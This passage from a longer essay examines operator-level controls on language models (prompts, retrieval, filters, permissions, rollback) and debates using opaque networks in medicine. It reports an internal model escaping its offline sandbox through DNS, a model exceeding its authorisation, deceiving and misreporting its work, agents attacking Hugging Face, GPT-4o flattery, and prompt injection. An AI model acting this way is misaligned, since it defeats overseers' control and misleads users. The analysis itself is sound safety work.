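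An alarm is only useful if somebody acts on it quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, while OpenAI was training an internal research model. The model was supposed to work offline, but it used a weakness in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent taking one action every ten seconds could take 90 actions before such an alert and about 900 more before the stop. If an action could do serious harm, the software would have to block it or suspend the agent automatically.

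An operator also can't tell from a log alone whether an action was permitted. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder and it deletes 300 old files, the log records every deletion, but someone still has to decide whether the request covered them. The operator can automate that decision only if it has written down the task's limits in a form that software can check.

### Instructions in the prompt

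The fifth step of the argument leaves out several ways to control the network without changing its weights. An operator can change its inputs, its outputs, and what it is able to do.

The quickest of these controls is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator's software places before the user's text. Developers, hosts and interface customers can all write one, though the provider may have added its own instructions to a customer's. Removing an instruction restores the earlier input exactly, whereas undoing an edit to the weights can leave damage. An operator can test an instruction by running the same requests with and without it.

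An operator can guarantee that an instruction is in the input, but not that the output will follow it. Adding "always state doses in milligrams" may change 98% of relevant answers and leave the rest unchanged. It may also affect other answers, because the network processes the instruction along with every request.

xAI's chatbot Grok is an example of how far a single change can reach. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt that Grok used to answer people on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which says that the change was unauthorised, broke xAI's rules and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made repeated statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok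 kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got round xAI's review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI promised stricter reviews and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Anyone can read a prompt, so this opens part of the system to the kind of inspection that software teams give to code. But the published text doesn't show how the network will respond to it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes further trouble that year, including comments in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll. xAI hadn't said whether the change of 14 May was responsible for those.

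The Grok case is a reason to apply to prompts the controls that companies already use for important code. Editing a prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour for every user within minutes, so a second person should approve each edit, and the operator should keep every version and run the regression tests before using a new one.

### Retrieved documents

An operator can have ordinary software search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages into the prompt, rather than rely on what the model learned in training. All three kinds of operator can do this. When the recommended dose of a drug changes, the hospital replaces one document, and the next relevant search finds the new dose. The section on editing described several experiments in which putting a fact in the prompt worked better than writing it into the weights.

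The operator controls which documents are in the collection, but two later steps can still fail. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread or ignore the right one. If the search succeeds 95% of the time and the model then uses the passage correctly 97% of the time, about 92% of the answers are right. An engineer can narrow down the cause of a failure by checking the stored prompt. If the right passage is missing, the fault is in the search, which is ordinary software she can debug.

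Documents can also introduce new faults. An outdated leaflet will produce outdated answers, and a document from outside may contain hidden instructions (prompt injection). An operator can reduce this risk by choosing who may add documents to the collection.

### Filters

A filter examines an input before the network receives it, or an output before the user does, and blocks or changes it if necessary. Any operator can add one to its own traffic. Some filters are classifiers, which, like probes, make mistakes. Others apply fixed rules, which can offer the kind of guarantee software engineers are used to.

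The car dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1 could add a program that blocks every message containing a price below the minimum. Engineers can test this program completely at and around the limit, but it would miss "one dollar" unless somebody had thought of prices written as words. In a safer design, the network identifies which car the customer means, and ordinary code looks up the price and inserts it into the reply. An offer is then valid only when that code issues it, whatever else the network writes.

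The hospital can do something similar with doses by requiring the model to give the drug, the amount and the patient's weight in separate fields. A program then compares the amount with a table of maximum doses. It will catch every dose above the table's limit, provided the model has copied the weight correctly. It won't catch a dose that is too low, or the right dose of the wrong drug.

Filters also block some good answers. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests would turn away 500,000 a day at a service that receives 100 million of them. Checking complete answers also adds a delay, because the user cannot see any of the answer until the filter has checked all of it.

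### Limits on tools and permissions

When a model can take actions, operators can constrain it most effectively through the software that carries them out. If the hospital's chatbot has an account that can read patients' records but can't change them, no prompt or flaw in the weights will alter a record through that account. This guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, because conventional software enforces it, and engineers can review and test that software by itself.

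Whoever runs an agent's tools can limit what the agent does with them. This is often a customer that uses the model through a programming interface. Even though the customer knows nothing about the model's weights, it can decide what the agent may do on the customer's systems and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

Permissions fail when the surrounding software has a flaw, as OpenAI discovered when its offline agent reached a chatbot through DNS. They also can't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. An agent allowed to send email can send a wrong or embarrassing message. Narrower permissions reduce such risks but also make the agent less useful, so operators have to decide how much access each task needs.

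### Fixed versions and staged release

Customers can avoid some surprises by choosing a fixed version of a model, where the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the latest. The weights then stay the same until the customer has tested a newer version on its own questions. A host has more control over its version because it keeps a copy of the weights on its own machines.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. For example, a customer who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have had requests misrouted. Providers also retire old models, and a pinned model's knowledge becomes more out of date every month.

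Any operator can use a staged release, giving a new version to a small share of its users and comparing the results before going further. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and the first stage covers 1% of 100 million daily conversations, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, and the other 99% of conversations won't be exposed to it. The operator must still recognise those 100 cases as failures, and will miss them if nobody measures the relevant quality.

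### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

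Changing the weights of two rewards can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.81. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.80.

OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. Although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, the company relied on the favourable numbers. The trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery makes them like the answers more.

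OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

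Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality. OpenAI also responded as engineers often do to a bad software release, by restoring the earlier version before it fully understood the cause. It then added tests for flattery to its approval process and said it would block future releases that had behavioural problems, even if their metrics were good.

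A rollback can guarantee a return to earlier weights, including their known faults. To restore the earlier behaviour, the operator also has to bring back the matching prompt, filters and serving software. Even a full rollback can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. A developer or host can roll back at any time if it has kept the old version, while a customer can do so only if the provider still offers it.

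A developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the model, but it cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded. Each host decides whether to keep running its copy. When OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as one reason that weights cannot be recalled once they are out, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr.

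### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without asking for further instructions. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done.

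Mint reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off: the model had become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. The same training can produce both, because a reward that depends only on finishing the task also favours a model that finishes by getting round a restriction.

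The result was not obvious from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. For that model, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The test drew on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

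Other tests were less reassuring. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a correction of 9 September, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The Institute's finding and the more reassuring results can both be correct, because a model may stay within its limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another.

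In November 2026 OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems after the security incidents and had resumed only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI had therefore tightened permissions as well as changing the model.

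It is less clear whether the new version corrected the faults of GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety document for the release, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, however, the new version may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. The document also reports more signs that the model recognises tests, which makes good results harder to interpret.

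Holding back a release protects users from every fault in that version, including those nobody has found. Mainly developers can do this, and it works only when testing finds a problem and the company is willing to act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o despite a warning from its own testers, but in September 2026 it held back a release and gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks.

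### Levers that leave the weights alone

The table lists what each kind of operator can do. A developer here also serves its own model to users.

| Lever | Developer | Host | Interface customer | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside any from the provider | The instruction is in the input |
| Retrieved documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | The collection holds only documents the operator chose |
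| Filters on inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own traffic | Nothing that breaks a rule the code can check gets through |
| Limits on tools and permissions | For tools it runs | For tools it runs | For tools it runs | The software refuses any action outside the list |
| Fixed model version | Yes | Yes, with its own copy | While the provider offers it | The weights stay the same |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes, among its own users | Yes, among its own users | A new fault reaches only a chosen share of users at first |
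| Rollback | Yes, from saved versions | Yes, from saved versions | If the provider still offers the old version | The earlier weights return |
| Withdrawal | Yes, except for copies others have downloaded | Can stop running the model | Can stop using the model | The operator's own service produces no more outputs from it |

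## Whether a network that cannot be inspected is fit for serious use

A hospital can stop a chatbot from altering patients' records and check the doses it recommends against a table, but it still has to decide whether to use the chatbot for medical work at all. Boiten calls large networks unmanageable from a software engineering perspective and concludes that using them in serious contexts is "irresponsible".

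### From "unmanageable" to "irresponsible"

Boiten's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious uses require trustworthy software, which in turn requires managed, transparent and accountable development.
2. Nobody can develop a large neural network that way, because the tools engineers use to manage complexity don't work on it.
3. Professionals should therefore keep large networks out of serious uses.

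The difficulties with tracing, editing and testing networks mainly support the claim that nobody can manage their development. Development could still be transparent, because a developer could publish its data sources, test results and reasons for releasing a model even if nobody could read the weights. Some of the secrecy is a choice, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls deliberate opacity. The usual excuses for it are trade secrecy and the fear that people will game the system.

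Accountability depends more on laws and contracts than on mathematics. Boiten recalls that by about 2018 hardly anybody considered designers responsible for the results of their algorithms. This is a fair complaint about the industry, but a court can order a company to pay for a harmful answer without knowing which weights produced it.

Boiten allows some exceptions. He accepts a network as a limited component of a larger system if that system can reliably detect and manage the network's errors. He also accepts networks in fields such as weather prediction, where people have always expected probabilities rather than certainty.

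These exceptions weaken his first premise, because weather forecasts are a serious use. Airlines and flood services depend on them, and a network that predicts rain can be as hard to interpret as a chatbot. People can trust it because its forecasts include probabilities that they can soon check against the weather. If it gives a 30% chance of rain on 1,000 unrelated days, rain should fall on about 300 of them, and a count below 270 or above 330 would suggest a fault. A more defensible premise is that people need some other ground for trust when they can't discover errors in time. Inspecting the system is one such ground, and medicine has long relied on another.

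### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that accuracy, established by careful testing, matters more in medicine than explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against most medical uses of unexplained AI, calls this argument the best objection to its position. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) proposes testing AI in stages before release and monitoring it afterwards, as regulators do with drugs.

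If "transparent" means that somebody understands the mechanism, the comparison refutes Boiten's first premise. But a drug trial is good evidence partly because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and human biology changes little between the trial and the pharmacy. Networks are more sensitive to their surroundings. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) cite a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. It had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

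Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patients with the people in the training data, whether or not the network explains its answers. But this comparison is much harder for a language model, because its training data is trillions of words rather than records of a defined group of patients. Drug trials have a milder form of the same weakness. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) points out that trial participants often don't represent ordinary patients and that trial results can quickly become outdated.

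Updates are a greater problem for the comparison with drugs, because a developer can change every weight in a model and keep its name, while a drug company can't rely on an old trial after changing the molecule. If a trial takes a year and the provider replaces the model every three months, the published result describes a model four versions old. Some medical systems continue to learn while in use, and *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) discusses the drawbacks of this in a separate chapter. Operators can avoid these changes by using a fixed version, but only while it remains available.

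Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, while people can ask a chatbot anything. A trial of its advice on sore throats would not show whether its advice on chest pain is good. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, but most tests of networks measure only whether the answers are right. Even an accurate network may not help patients if doctors ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Holding networks to the standard for drugs would therefore require much more evidence than most networks now have.

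### Experts who cannot fully explain themselves

Human judgment is partly opaque too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that intensive-care doctors rely partly on intuition when deciding whom to admit, and that people rarely demand as much explanation from them as from AI. Insisting on explanations can also reduce accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* observes that doctors can give reasons for a prognosis but may be wrong more often than an unexplained network. If doctors were wrong about 10% of patients and the network about 6%, relying on the doctors would produce 40 more wrong prognoses per 1,000 patients.

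For some decisions, people want more than a low error rate. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that an unexplained but reliable network is no worse than aspirin if only medical outcomes matter. But patients also make choices about their own treatment, and hospitals must share scarce resources fairly. Both call for reasons that people can follow and dispute. Unlike someone taking aspirin for a headache, a patient who doesn't get an intensive-care bed has a claim to such reasons. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that requiring reasons for a network's decisions is not a double standard, because an opaque decision can threaten a person's autonomy whether a human or a machine makes it.

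Experts are also personally accountable. A doctor can lose her licence, and colleagues can question her about a case. Different doctors also make different mistakes, so a second opinion is worth having, but if every doctor in a city consults the same model, the second opinion may repeat the first one's error.

### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

If people have a right to reasons, one solution is to use a model that they can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if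 the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

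With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A judge can see at once that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short model also needs fewer entries, so people make fewer errors filling it in. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

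Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She also objects to using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten. Even if they always agree, the simpler model might rely on different factors from the original.

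Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. She thinks companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, because they profit from secret models and often don't suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction.

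Rudin's argument is convincing for the kind of data CORELS used, which consists of a few meaningful facts about each person. But COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says people could probably understand it if its maker published it. The example shows that secrecy brought no extra accuracy, but it doesn't show that a few rules could replace a language model. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can interpret a patient's own description of her symptoms, and readable networks like those of Gao and colleagues still need far more computation than ordinary ones. Rudin's proposed ban would allow a language model in such cases, because it applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

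In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball argues that large networks may never be fully explainable. He compares them to markets and the products of evolution, which are orderly although nobody designed them. Like Worden, he suggests that the only way to find out what such a system will do may be to run it, a property the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls "computational irreducibility". If so, a network that people could fully understand would also be less powerful. Ball concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well".

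Ball's conclusion is sound but limited, since a regulator can ask for useful explanations without demanding perfect ones. He also expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps even very, predictable. His argument is weaker as a reply to Rudin. A language model may need to be complicated to hold a conversation, but that doesn't show that a court needs a complicated model to predict arrests.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications from the later debate and found no consensus and no trend over time. They think the case against opaque systems is compelling when a system makes decisions by itself, but much weaker when the system advises a doctor who also has other evidence. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, however, people seem to become worse at noticing a model's major errors when it is presented as explainable.

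### What rule-makers require instead of inspection

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. In examples from the European Commission, a system is high-risk if it suggests invitations to health screening and judges who is eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care can fall outside that category, even if it uses the same technology.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data and keep technical documentation. The system must log events automatically and allow people to oversee it and override its outputs. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring its performance. Customers must be able to interpret the outputs well enough to use them properly, but the Act doesn't require anyone to understand individual weights.

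The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a network counts as a significant design change, since it can change every weight without changing the architecture.

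The Act largely accepts Boiten's first premise, because its duties concern management, transparency and accountability. It works around the second by applying those duties to the provider's process and records instead of the network's internal workings. Human oversight is the least certain part. Boiten expects little of it, and Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, doubts that a doctor will always have the final say in practice, partly because people tend to assume the computer knows best. An overseer is most useful when she has enough time to consider information that the network lacks, such as what a nurse can see by looking at a patient.

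A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make after the product is approved, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a network that reads eye scans might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the result only if it detects at least 95% of the disease cases in a set of images reserved for testing.

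This procedure is based on the view that somebody must manage the development of a serious system, and can do so even if the system is retrained. It works best when the manufacturer can describe both the change and the test precisely. That is realistic for an eye scanner, but much harder for a general chatbot whose next version may behave differently on any subject.

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, examine its data, add protection in the surrounding design and assemble the evidence into an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For instance, a car might use a separate radar to brake for an obstacle that the network missed in the camera image. This approach accounts for the second premise because it is based on the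 assumption that the network will sometimes fail. It resembles Boiten's own exception for components whose errors a larger system can manage.

Aviation keeps its own certification system, but under the Omnibus, EU aviation rulemakers must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they deal with AI safety components (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

### One model for emails and emergencies

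Suppose a hospital uses one language model both to draft emails and to decide how urgently patients need care. The network is equally hard to inspect in both jobs because the weights are the same, but the hospital needs very different evidence that the model is fit for each.

When the model drafts emails, an employee reads each draft and decides whether to send it. She usually knows what she wanted to say, so she can recognise most errors. If 3% of drafts contain a mistake and she catches nine in ten of those mistakes, 0.3% of the emails go out with a mistake. The hospital could justify this use by testing a few hundred typical drafts, checking a sample of sent emails and preventing the model from sending anything itself. If it later let the model send emails without review, it would need new evidence, because an employee would no longer be catching most of the mistakes.

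A triage error is harder to notice and can be fatal. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health service that OpenAI launched to the public in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 patient descriptions, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer.

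| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In the other 33 emergency responses, the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. This is alarming, but it doesn't mean that the service misses half of all emergencies, because the four descriptions covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such error in 128 responses. That evidence is also limited, because 32 responses about the same condition are not independent in the way that 32 separate patients would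 be.

A safeguard around the model was unreliable too. The service was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who mentioned suicide. When a patient described thoughts of taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none when the description also included normal laboratory results.

Newer models may do better. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 invented cases. Records of real patients better reflect ordinary use. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models on 39,375 patients from a university hospital's emergency department. But a study of old records can't show how nurses and patients would act on a model's advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues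 therefore call for prospective tests, which follow new patients, before companies offer such systems to the public on a large scale.

The hospital should compare the model with its present practice, since *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may misjudge a substantial minority of cases. By the 3/n bound, the hospital would need to test the model on about 300 different emergencies without a miss to show by itself that the model misses fewer than 1% of them. If 5% of arrivals are emergencies, the hospital would have to test the model on about 6,000 patients, and start again after each update.

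The hospital could accept weaker evidence if the model were allowed to raise a nurse's urgency rating but never lower it. If the nurse misses 5% of emergencies and the model misses 20%, together they would miss only 1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same unusual cases. The arrangement can still do harm if the nurse relies on the model and becomes less careful, or if too many false alarms keep other patients waiting. The hospital can measure both effects during a trial without being able to explain the model's weights.
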